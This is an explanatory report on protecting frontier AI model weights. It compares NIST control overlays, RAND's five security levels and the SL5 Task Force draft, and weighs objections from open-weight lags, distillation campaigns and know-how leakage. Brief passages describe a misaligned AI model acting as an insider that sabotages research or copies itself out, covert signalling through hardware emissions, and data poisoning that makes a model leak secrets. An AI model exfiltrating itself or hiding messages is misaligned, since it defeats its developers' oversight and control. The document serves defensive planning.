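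A frontier developer might eventually have to combine a general baseline, the supercomputer overlay for the machines, the COSIS overlay for the development work, and whatever guidelines follow from the data centre draft. These documents could easily overlap or conflict. A checkpoint, for example, is a file on a supercomputer in one document and a model component in another, and the two might call for different protection. The Foundation for American Innovation supports NIST's use of overlays but wants the agency to extend its work to AI infrastructure and the particular threats to it. The foundation's proposal would put much of this guidance in one place.

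### Whether a moderate baseline is enough against states

The supercomputer overlay starts from the moderate baseline, which is for systems whose compromise would do serious harm, but not severe or catastrophic harm. Under NIST's rating rule, a cluster that trains frontier models would often belong in the high category. Its likely attackers include foreign intelligence services. Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on an overlay with a moderate baseline, even though they expect state-sponsored attackers at the access zone. The Foundation for American Innovation includes capable state attackers and insiders in its threat model, and recommends starting from the high baseline.

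Supporters of an overlay can reply that Guo and colleagues chose the moderate baseline to suit a wide range of supercomputers, many of them at universities, and expect operators with greater needs to add to it. The notes on the 60 tailored controls could also be applied to the high baseline, which contains everything in the moderate one. The high baseline has 370 controls and enhancements and the moderate one has 288, so 82 more would need to be examined in light of how a cluster works. NIST could manage that review, but it would be tedious for every developer to do it separately.

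This answers the objection about the number of controls but not the one about the compromises. The notes allow long sessions, sparse logs in the storage zone and unencrypted internal traffic, based on a trade-off between performance and the risks of a moderate-impact system. Applying the same notes to a high baseline would keep those trade-offs. Someone would have to reassess each one against the threat of a foreign intelligence service trying to copy the weights, and several would probably no longer be justified.

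NIST acknowledges that even its high baseline does not address such attackers. An overlay can add controls from the rest of the catalogue or introduce new ones, and one aimed at SL5, the top of RAND's scale, already exists. But choosing the controls first requires deciding which attacker they should stop. NIST's impact levels can't settle that, because they measure the damage a breach would do, not the attacker's skill.

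## The view that frontier weights need purpose-built security levels

People who want purpose-built levels first decide who might try to steal a model and estimate what that attacker can do, then choose defences that should be enough to stop the theft. Two developers that claim the same level are claiming to stop the same kind of attacker, which a customer could not learn from two matching ISO 27001 certificates.

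The idea comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which proposes five security levels. RAND observes that general frameworks, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own requirements. This is reasonable for a company whose security failures mostly hurt the company itself. It is less reasonable for a frontier developer, because a theft might also harm the public, and because organisations without a common standard can reach very different ideas of what good security requires.

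RAND conceded that a security team given fixed levels may work through the list and neglect problems specific to its organisation. It leaned towards fixed levels anyway, partly because frontier developers had begun to publish policies that matched each model's dangerous capabilities to the attackers it should be protected against. Those policies did not yet include concrete security plans, and RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

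### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, least privilege, fairly frequent software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, mandatory outside reviews |
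| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights harder to copy, an insider threat programme, attack exercises by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated weight storage, confidential computing, logs protected by hardware |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material |

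The scale classifies operations, not attackers, so the same attacker can appear at more than one level. A skilled criminal group operates at SL2 when it attacks whoever happens to be vulnerable, and at SL3 when it puts real effort into one target. The most capable states can run SL4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve SL5 operations for a handful of targets.

Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. To draw up the lists, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists, and catalogued 38 ways to steal weights. It generally placed each measure at the lowest level where attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. RAND then revised the lists over several rounds of expert comment, so the result depends on judgement as well as scoring.

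Much of SL1 and SL2 would be familiar to anyone who has worked with NIST's catalogue. RAND also uses general standards at higher levels. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which covers sensitive government information held by contractors. SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, but only as one of about forty items that the level adds. FedRAMP's controls overlap with many of the other items, but a cloud provider could hold the authorisation without having isolated its weight storage or used hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

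The assumptions defenders can make also change from level to level. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. From SL3 upwards, defenders have to assume that an attacker may already have unexpected access. At SL4, they stop trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and RAND expects a significantly greater loss of productivity and convenience as a result. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

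RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, its highest level, than for SL4. It says an SL4 system can "likely thwart" most of the relevant attacks, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, it said that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. RAND had avoided measures that needed novel research, but engineers still had to develop several of the measures it chose. One unsolved problem was how to serve customers from a model protected at SL5, since RAND wanted weights kept on an isolated network except when in production use.

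RAND warns that extra effort in one area does not make up for a gap in another, such as a less secure second copy of the weights. A claim to have reached a security level therefore has to cover every place where the model is in use. RAND considered training, research, internal use, service to customers, and copies that other organisations run on their own machines.

### How settled the levels are

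RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and expects them to need corrections. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, calls them preliminary.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they differed over details, with some wanting slightly more and others slightly less. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

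This matters because much of the case for purpose-built levels rests on the threat from states. The best-supported part of the scale resembles existing good practice, while the measures that would distinguish a frontier developer from a well-run bank depend on much more contested judgements. The top of RAND's scale is still useful as a shared vocabulary, but a developer that implemented every SL5 measure would have weaker grounds for confidence than one that implemented every SL2 measure.

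RAND has since built on the scale, presenting a standard for SL3 in July 2026. That month, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They note that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen technique could save a rival years of work.

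Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give these insights a separate set of five levels, matched to the same five classes of attack. A company can store weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight may be in someone's notes, on a screen or in a conversation. Protecting insights from a state would therefore disrupt daily work more than protecting weights would. They suggest a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. But they say protecting insights requires securing the underlying models first, because a thief can learn some of the techniques from stolen weights.

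### The SL5 Task Force and the attacker it assumes

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that wants frontier developers to be able to reach the top of RAND's scale by 2028 or 2029. It began in March 2025, and about 100 people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre companies. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but say this does not imply endorsement.

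The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to, but it isn't asking them to adopt it today. This is why Thiergart and colleagues write about preserving "optionality".

They have in mind a state attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. These people spend years on the operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. Few companies plan for such an attacker, because few own anything that would justify the expense.

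Thiergart and colleagues think a developer will own something of that kind when its models can nearly automate AI research. At that point, they argue, a model could be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the answers the company sells to customers. This assumption shapes the whole design because it makes a network that customers cannot reach easier to accept.

The draft also covers more assets than RAND's original report, which dealt only with theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research and software that would help someone build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could use to poison a model, and outputs that a rival could use to distil one. They also treat a misaligned AI model, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. Many defences against a state would also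 work against such a model, but this version includes no measures designed for it.

### Why the draft is an overlay, and why it is incomplete

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, combining the attacker RAND defined with NIST's format. Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for using an overlay. High-security organisations have long experience using the NIST catalogue, a company that uses NIST controls can adopt the draft more easily, and readers can see what SL5 adds without having to read through rules they already follow.

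For most controls, Thiergart and colleagues quote NIST's text and then add guidance or fill in its blanks. They apply AC-3(2), dual authorization, to operations involving the weights, and they adopt an enhancement of PE-19, the control for electronic emissions. They also reinterpret some controls. For example, SI-3 normally covers viruses and other malicious code, but the draft extends it to poisoned training data and to prompts designed to make a model misbehave.

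SC-7, the boundary control, shows how different the intended system is from an ordinary one. Part of it requires the operator to separate publicly accessible components from the internal network, with a blank for specifying physical or logical separation. Thiergart and colleagues fill in "not applicable" because an SL5 network has no publicly accessible components.

The draft is only a partial overlay. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as building a facility, buying hardware and setting up a programme to vet staff. A company can change its password rules in a week, but adding electromagnetic shielding to a finished building takes longer, and a security feature can't be added to a chip once the design has gone to the factory. A developer that waited until its model was clearly worth a billion-dollar attack would still be years away from having some of the necessary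 defences.

These priorities make sense, but they mean that an assessor could not use version 0.1 to declare that a site has reached SL5. Thiergart and colleagues plan to add most of the ordinary controls later by building on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold classified information up to the Secret level. Those requirements already incorporate FedRAMP High. The finished standard would therefore add the SL5 measures to a large body of general controls.

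### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The draft groups its measures into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. The network stream determines much of what the others have to protect.

An SL5 network is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The company trains its most sensitive models there and uses them for its own work. The network can still extend over several sites, including an office in San Francisco, as long as every site follows the SL5 rules. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier. If one device has a hidden flaw, the other should still keep the traffic secret.

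This network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves. Any system that needs direct access to the weights has to run in one, whether the purpose is to train the model, produce answers with it, or study its inner workings. Each enclave contains as little software as possible and runs only code that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed. The rest of the network has looser rules, so AI models can run research experiments there in confined environments.

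Each enclave has a physical cap on how much data can leave it, in case all other defences fail. An enclave must fit within one facility. Enclaves at different sites must not connect directly over a network, and any transfer that would exceed the cap must travel on encrypted physical media.

This would seriously restrict training runs spread over several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training might be infeasible under their rules. They offer one speculative alternative for reinforcement learning, in which the sites would work separately and exchange physical media once a day.

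### Rules borrowed from intelligence buildings

For the physical stream, Thiergart and colleagues draw on Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The directive has detailed rules on construction, alarms, access and eavesdropping, many of which have no direct equivalent in NIST's catalogue.

Under the draft, all equipment on the SL5 network sits inside "red zones". The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone form a continuous barrier that muffles sound. The draft forbids windows unless a safety code requires them, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. All equipment must use cables and have its wireless functions removed or disabled, and the draft bans cameras and microphones for video calls. Other parts of the same building can be "black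 zones", with no network path to the protected information.

A red zone also needs shielding against electronic emissions. Racks that process the most sensitive models need a second layer, which must reduce the power of escaping signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold, over a wide range of frequencies. One reason for the second layer is that an advanced AI model might be able to send covert messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

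The draft is stricter than the rules for intelligence buildings in one respect. Those rules require hardened, alarmed conduits only for cables that carry unencrypted traffic out of the protected area, but Thiergart and colleagues require them for all traffic that leaves a red zone from a weight enclave, even if it is encrypted.

The draft is weaker on accreditation. A government body normally accredits an intelligence facility, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would do it. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions, and they are right to doubt it, because a security officer who works for the developer might hesitate to fail a building on which the company has spent a lot of money.

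### Machines, people and suppliers

The machine stream would let accelerators protect the weights even from the server they are plugged into, mainly by decrypting data only inside the chip. The personnel stream grades staff on a five-step scale, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for those who can access the weights.

In the supply chain stream, Thiergart and colleagues follow NIST guidance on hardware, such as keeping an inventory of suppliers, inspecting components and testing for counterfeits. They also treat outside data as part of the supply chain, because a poisoned document could do as much harm as a tampered chip. New data would stay in a separate staging area until automated tools had screened it, and people would review what the tools flagged.

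The screening is the weak point because, according to Thiergart and colleagues, the best available tools cannot reliably catch harmful content prepared by a sophisticated attacker. They still require developers to use the staging area and to invest in better detection, but this part of the draft offers limited protection until detection improves.

### What the task force has not settled

Thiergart and colleagues single out three uncertainties that could change the design:

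- whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, or needs a government to help;
- whether anyone can build reliable screening for hostile data;
- whether encryption can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several approved devices in a row.

The draft's appendix lists many smaller open questions, and the answers to some would greatly affect the cost of a site. They include whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how much shielding a rack needs, how large the cap on outgoing data should be, and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The draft is meant to tell companies what to start building, but a company that started today would have to guess at several of these answers.

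### A data centre that only runs finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more radical design, a purpose-built SL5 facility that would only run trained models (inference). The facility would be divided into strictly separate parts, with links that include data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. An attacker who took over a computer on the receiving side of a diode could not use that link to send the weights back out.

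The designers would leave out every feature the facility does not need. For the most important components, they would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the design meets its specification. They would also keep the software fixed, limit outside connections and restrict physical access.

Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young explained the reasoning for this kind of site in a talk earlier that year. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) considers how to protect an AI data centre from a state and concludes that adding controls to a general-purpose site has "limited upside". A general-purpose site has to accept new software, connect to networks and admit technicians, and an attacker can exploit any of these. Leaving out one of these features removes that route of attack, while a control can only make it harder to use.

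Comer and Young used a method from safety engineering that starts with the losses a system must avoid, before considering particular attacks or controls. They listed the steps a data centre must carry out, cut as many steps and features as they could, limited what the remaining parts may do, and repeated the process. Their data centre, which they compare to a factory, would work intermittently and tolerate delays. It would have fixed software, no networking, tight restrictions on what could be brought in, and very few people on site.

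Thiergart (2025) similarly argued in a conference talk, *Security*, that every addition to a system gives attackers more to target, so reaching SL5 would require radically simpler systems. But the draft standard she later co-wrote keeps much more of how an ordinary AI company works, including office access, frequent experiments and the training of new models.

RAND's design gives up most of that. The site would not train models, and its fixed software would suit a company badly if engineers wanted to change the system every week. RAND acknowledges that the restrictions limit general use, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which are very different from running an ordinary chatbot for millions of users.

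These sacrifices help explain how RAND could say in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and in 2026 that such a facility could be built with proven technologies. The later claim covers a much narrower task and leaves out the cluster where the model was trained. If a developer trained a model at SL3 and then moved it to an SL5 site for use, a state could steal the copy at the training cluster.

### The level that developers meet now

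Published estimates of where frontier developers stand are few and rough. Thiergart (2025) gave the most specific one in May of that year. She estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said that this was her own estimate and that none of it was public. She was co-leading the SL5 Task Force at the time, so she had unusually good contacts in the industry, but she did not describe how others could check the estimate.

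Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say more cautiously that the measures at their lower levels match good practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". Their evidence came from expert discussions and a literature review, not inspections, and their levels concern insights instead of weights. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosts the task force, says that current best practice does not reach SL5. It expects that, without a change of course, AI systems will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches that level.

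The estimates are compatible and suggest that developers were far from able to stop a determined state. But they all come from organisations that work to improve AI security, and Thiergart's is now well over a year old. A developer may have improved a great deal since then, and an outsider would struggle to tell because RAND did not write its benchmarks as a test that an auditor could apply.

### Objections to the levels, and the replies

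Critics can object that no one has shown that the higher levels work as a whole. Many of the parts come from existing government practice, including the shielded rooms and protected cables that US agencies have used for decades and the National Security Agency's rule about two encryption devices. But combining these parts around a large training cluster is new, and good components can still fail where they connect.

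Security against top state attackers is also inherently hard to test. The people a company hires to attack its systems can't match 1,000 experts working for several years with a state behind them. A long period without a known theft wouldn't prove much either, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

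Supporters plan to answer part of this objection with prototypes. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the task force intends to produce working prototypes, including cluster-scale security measures, and proposals for joint research with government agencies. RAND also recommends starting the detailed design and prototyping of its inference sites. A prototype could show whether researchers can still work behind an air gap and whether the accelerators run at a useful speed. It would provide less evidence of resistance to a top-priority attack, for which the best evidence may always be indirect.

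Another objection is the burden on AI companies. Under SL5, RAND prioritises security over availability so strongly that a critical fault in a live system might take longer to fix, because engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose it. Thiergart (2025) herself said that the extreme separation of information typical of government programmes would have prohibitive costs for AI companies, and that few frontier engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

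In response, the task force proposes that a developer pay early for the building, the hardware and the vetting programme, while its researchers would face the restrictions only once the company activated SL5. This is a reasonable way to prepare for a danger that may not arrive, but it is expensive, because a company would have to pay for shielded buildings and special hardware years in advance and might never use them as intended. Thiergart has suggested that governments could encourage the investment by offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a given security level.

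The hardest objection to answer is that a private company may be unable to reach SL5. RAND said in 2024 that implementing all the measures would probably require help from the national security community. The draft standard supports this in several places. A private employer has to rely on information it can lawfully obtain, so it cannot investigate an applicant as thoroughly as a government can. Only the government and its contractors have access to the strongest encryption devices, which the National Security Agency certifies, and to a US programme for making chips in trusted factories.

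Thiergart and colleagues propose private substitutes, such as a disclosure form modelled on the one used for US security clearances, and note where these may fall short. In an earlier talk, Thiergart gave reasons not to copy the government system completely. Many technical staff at AI companies are not US citizens, some in positions that would be very hard to fill, and she considers the clearance process too slow for the industry. A developer might therefore need government help to vet its staff but be unable to use the government's existing procedure. The draft does not resolve this conflict.

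## The view that heavy protection of weights is not worth its cost

Sceptics of heavy protection don't all want the same thing.

Some people who hold this view favour open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for this in a 2024 essay. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists his reasons: privacy, the safety that comes from many people examining a model, and improvements from a wide community. Theft does little harm to a company that plans to publish its weights anyway. But if an attacker altered the weights before release, everyone who downloaded them would get the altered model. Such a company might rate its cluster low for confidentiality but high for integrity, and would then still need NIST's high baseline.

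Other sceptics want to keep weights secret but think the top security levels cost too much. They could accept all of SL2, and perhaps SL3, and still object to an isolated network.

### Open-weight models are only months behind

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. If the pattern holds, a thief who copies a typical frontier model gets capabilities that anyone will be able to download a few months later. Open-weight models are also good enough for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow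 so fast.

Four months is an average over many abilities, and the lag seems to be longer for at least one dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, and found a lag of four months on narrow hacking tasks and seven on longer exercises. Its previous measurement was six to ten months, so the lag may be shrinking. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, still found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed American models.

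Six months can matter a great deal to people who repair software. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. A sceptic can fairly say that anyone can now download this ability for free, however well Anthropic or OpenAI guards its own weights. But if closed models could do the same thing six months earlier, software makers had that time to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. A thief with a stolen closed model could have used the same six months to attack them.

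The lag is also an uncertain guide to the future, because it measures how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have reached now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal tracker, reports that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60, and no one could yet know how long an open model would take to reach that score. That time also depends on whether companies keep publishing their weights. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta seemed to be backing away from its earlier position.

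How much a thief gains depends on who the thief is and what the model can do. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by Multiplier, an organisation that recruits people to work on AI security, lists several harms to prevent. One is a terrorist using an unguarded model to make a biological weapon. The lag argument is fairly strong here, because a patient terrorist could wait for an open model, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison. Another harm is a state or company stealing a model that can improve itself and then losing control of it. A few months could be decisive in that case, and if the developer had kept the model for its own research, there might be no comparable open model.

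A rival state could also steal more than once. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A state that kept its access to a developer's network could take each new model as it appeared, and would have no lag while that access lasted.

The lag therefore weakens the case for secrecy at every security level. A developer would still have reason to keep the lower levels, because their passwords, updates and access limits also protect customers' data and keep the cluster running.

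### Competitors can copy a model by questioning it

A company can distil a rival's model using only the model's answers, so heavy protection of the weights would not prevent distillation.

Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China, has made the most detailed accusations. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes the aims of that campaign.

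| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, work with software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and work with software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and multi-step reasoning |

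Anthropic says the companies it accused in February bought access from resellers who run large networks of accounts and replace each banned account. It traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

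OpenAI and the White House made similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In April, the White House accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In July, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier*, 2026).

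The accused have disputed some of this. China's embassy called the April claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the White House memo as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation". Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters. The blogger ignacyr notes that Kratsios gave no public proof about Kimi K3, and reports Moonshot's answer that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train a leading model. That answer does not rule out distillation, because a developer can also apply it late, to a model that is already strong. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, argues that distillation saves the most at that stage.

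People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong at all. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method when a company applies it to its own models, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. The law is of limited help because current US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, and outsiders have not been able to check most of its evidence. Even so, if the accounts really were connected, the number of exchanges it reports would be hard to explain as ordinary use.

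It is uncertain how much a copier gains from distillation. Epoch AI estimates that imitating DeepSeek's R1 model takes around 4 billion tokens (fragments of words), and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. It guesses that distillation could make up for much, but probably not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Small imitations lose a lot of the original model's ability. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, an imitation with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use, and their developers would probably still need to run large-scale training by trial and error.

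A thief with the weights avoids these losses and gets the complete model at once. The thief can also query it without limit, and the developer cannot cut off access.

Developers can slow distillation, but capping each customer's usage would not be enough. The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, so if every account had been active throughout, each would have made only about 26 exchanges a day, fewer than many honest customers make. Anthropic instead looks for many accounts sending similar prompts, shares its findings with other companies, and has tightened checks on the kinds of accounts that resellers abuse most. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive but not to end it.

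By this argument, guarding any model that the public can use is worth less, whether the developer is at SL2 or SL5. The argument does not apply to a model that stays inside the company, which is the main subject of the SL5 draft. A developer could also respond by spending more on protecting its public interface, which a baseline covering only stored weights would leave out.

### Know-how leaves in people's heads

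Sceptics question why a company should heavily protect a finished model's weights when the method for training the next model can leak through a conversation. Researchers who change jobs also take with them what they learned about training models, and a rival with enough accelerators may need little else to build its own model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take this problem seriously in RAND's report on algorithmic insights. They count 44 routes by which someone could obtain a developer's know-how. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights and six are new:

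- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation;
- getting them from former employees;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- doing the same from inside;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning training data so that a model gathers secrets and leaks them.

Their experts were most worried about human sources. They also thought that even amateurs could use several of the 44 routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a secret can be small enough to leak through an overheard phone call, and give the example of the attention mechanism behind most modern language models.

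They nevertheless conclude that the problem is "not intractable". Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the know-how so that few people hold all of it. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and departing staff follow a set exit procedure. At level 3, the company sets up formal compartments with their own access lists, bans personal devices for research and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. Level 4 adds separate encryption for each compartment, limits on foreign travel and reviews of what staff post on social media. At level 5, staff may work in at most one of the most sensitive compartments and may not work on the protected know-how from home, and some might live on site.

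The lower levels look worth having, since they are cheap and would prevent much careless leakage. The case for the upper levels is much weaker. Researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that the strictest compartments would make this hard. Their evidence comes mostly from 20 experts, only one of whom listed AI research as an area of expertise. Those experts disagreed about whether the benefits of the most disruptive measures would justify the costs, and including more AI researchers might have sharpened the disagreement.

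Some know-how also spreads without a leak, since access controls cannot take away a rival's knowledge that something works. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months.

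But a stolen training method is worth little without computing power, data and skilled engineers, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, while a stolen model works immediately. A large AI company might gain more from the method, because it could use it in every later model, but a criminal group or a small state would gain far more from the weights. The argument is therefore an objection to paying for SL4 or SL5 protection of weights against a well-equipped rival while leaving the know-how exposed. It is a much weaker objection to the levels aimed at criminals.

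### A determined state will get the file eventually

People and software use a frontier model's weights every day, so the file has to be readable somewhere. SL5 is meant to stop an attacker that can spend years and up to $1 billion looking for one mistake. Some of RAND's experts thought no system could do much to hinder such an attacker.

Security specialists who share this doubt also complain that managers tend to refuse effective but very inconvenient measures, such as complete isolation or control over every supplier, and install something weaker that they describe as equivalent. A developer could then spend much of what SL5 costs without getting its protection.

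On this view, developers and governments should assume that a state will obtain the weights and should work to limit the harm. For example, software makers could fix flaws before a thief uses the model to find them, and governments could restrict the accelerators that the thief would need to run it on a large scale.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about open-weight models, because a secret that soon loses its value doesn't need to be protected for years. If open models catch up in four months, the developer only needs to keep each model secret for about that long. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 20% chance of stealing a given model in any year. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 67% over five years, but only about 7% over four months. Sceptics can reply that a state already inside the network would take each new model at once. That makes it important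 to find and remove intruders, but it doesn't show that doing so is impossible.

Imperfect protection can also be worth paying for. Even the most capable states can run only a handful of top-priority operations, so a developer that reached SL4 would force such a state to use one of them on that developer or choose another target.

Limiting the harm afterwards also has weaknesses. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, says that the AI systems that stopped one attack on his company could fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a hospital cannot adapt within a week, as a ransomware gang can. Restrictions on accelerators can also fail. Kratsios said that Moonshot had accessed banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The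 Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.

Spending on guarding weights also competes less directly with spending on limiting harm than the argument implies. The developer pays to guard the weights, while hospitals, software makers and governments would pay for most of the work of limiting harm. If a developer cancelled its shielded building, the savings would not necessarily go to a hospital.

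Doubts about whether controls can stop states are therefore a reason to hesitate over SL5, and perhaps over the most expensive parts of SL4. Those doubts don't apply to the controls that stop criminals and disgruntled employees, who don't have $1 billion or years to spend.

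## Who would steal weights, and by what routes

General security standards include suitable controls against thieves who use stolen passwords and unpatched software, but a developer that expects theft through the accelerators, the training software or the model itself needs protections that an office network doesn't. RAND (2024) catalogued 38 routes to a model's weights and estimated which attackers could use each one.

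### Five classes of attacker and nine kinds of route

RAND sorts operations by the people, time and money behind them into five classes, one for each of its security levels. RAND describes them roughly as follows:

- An amateur is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
- A lone professional has several weeks, up to $10,000 and some hacking infrastructure.
- A criminal group has about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. RAND puts insiders in this class too, because they can already reach sensitive systems, although they have far less skill and money.
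- A standard state operation has about 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications.
- A top-priority state operation has the 1,000 experts and $1 billion that the SL5 draft assumes.

RAND scored each route for each class by the chance that a single operation would succeed against a single target. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which is more than 80%. The table shows how many routes scored at least 3, meaning a chance of 40% or more.

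| Kind of route | All routes | Amateur | Lone professional | Criminal group or insider | State, standard | State, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Using existing credentials | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
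| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Physical access | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 38 | 3 | 5 | 19 | 29 | 36 |

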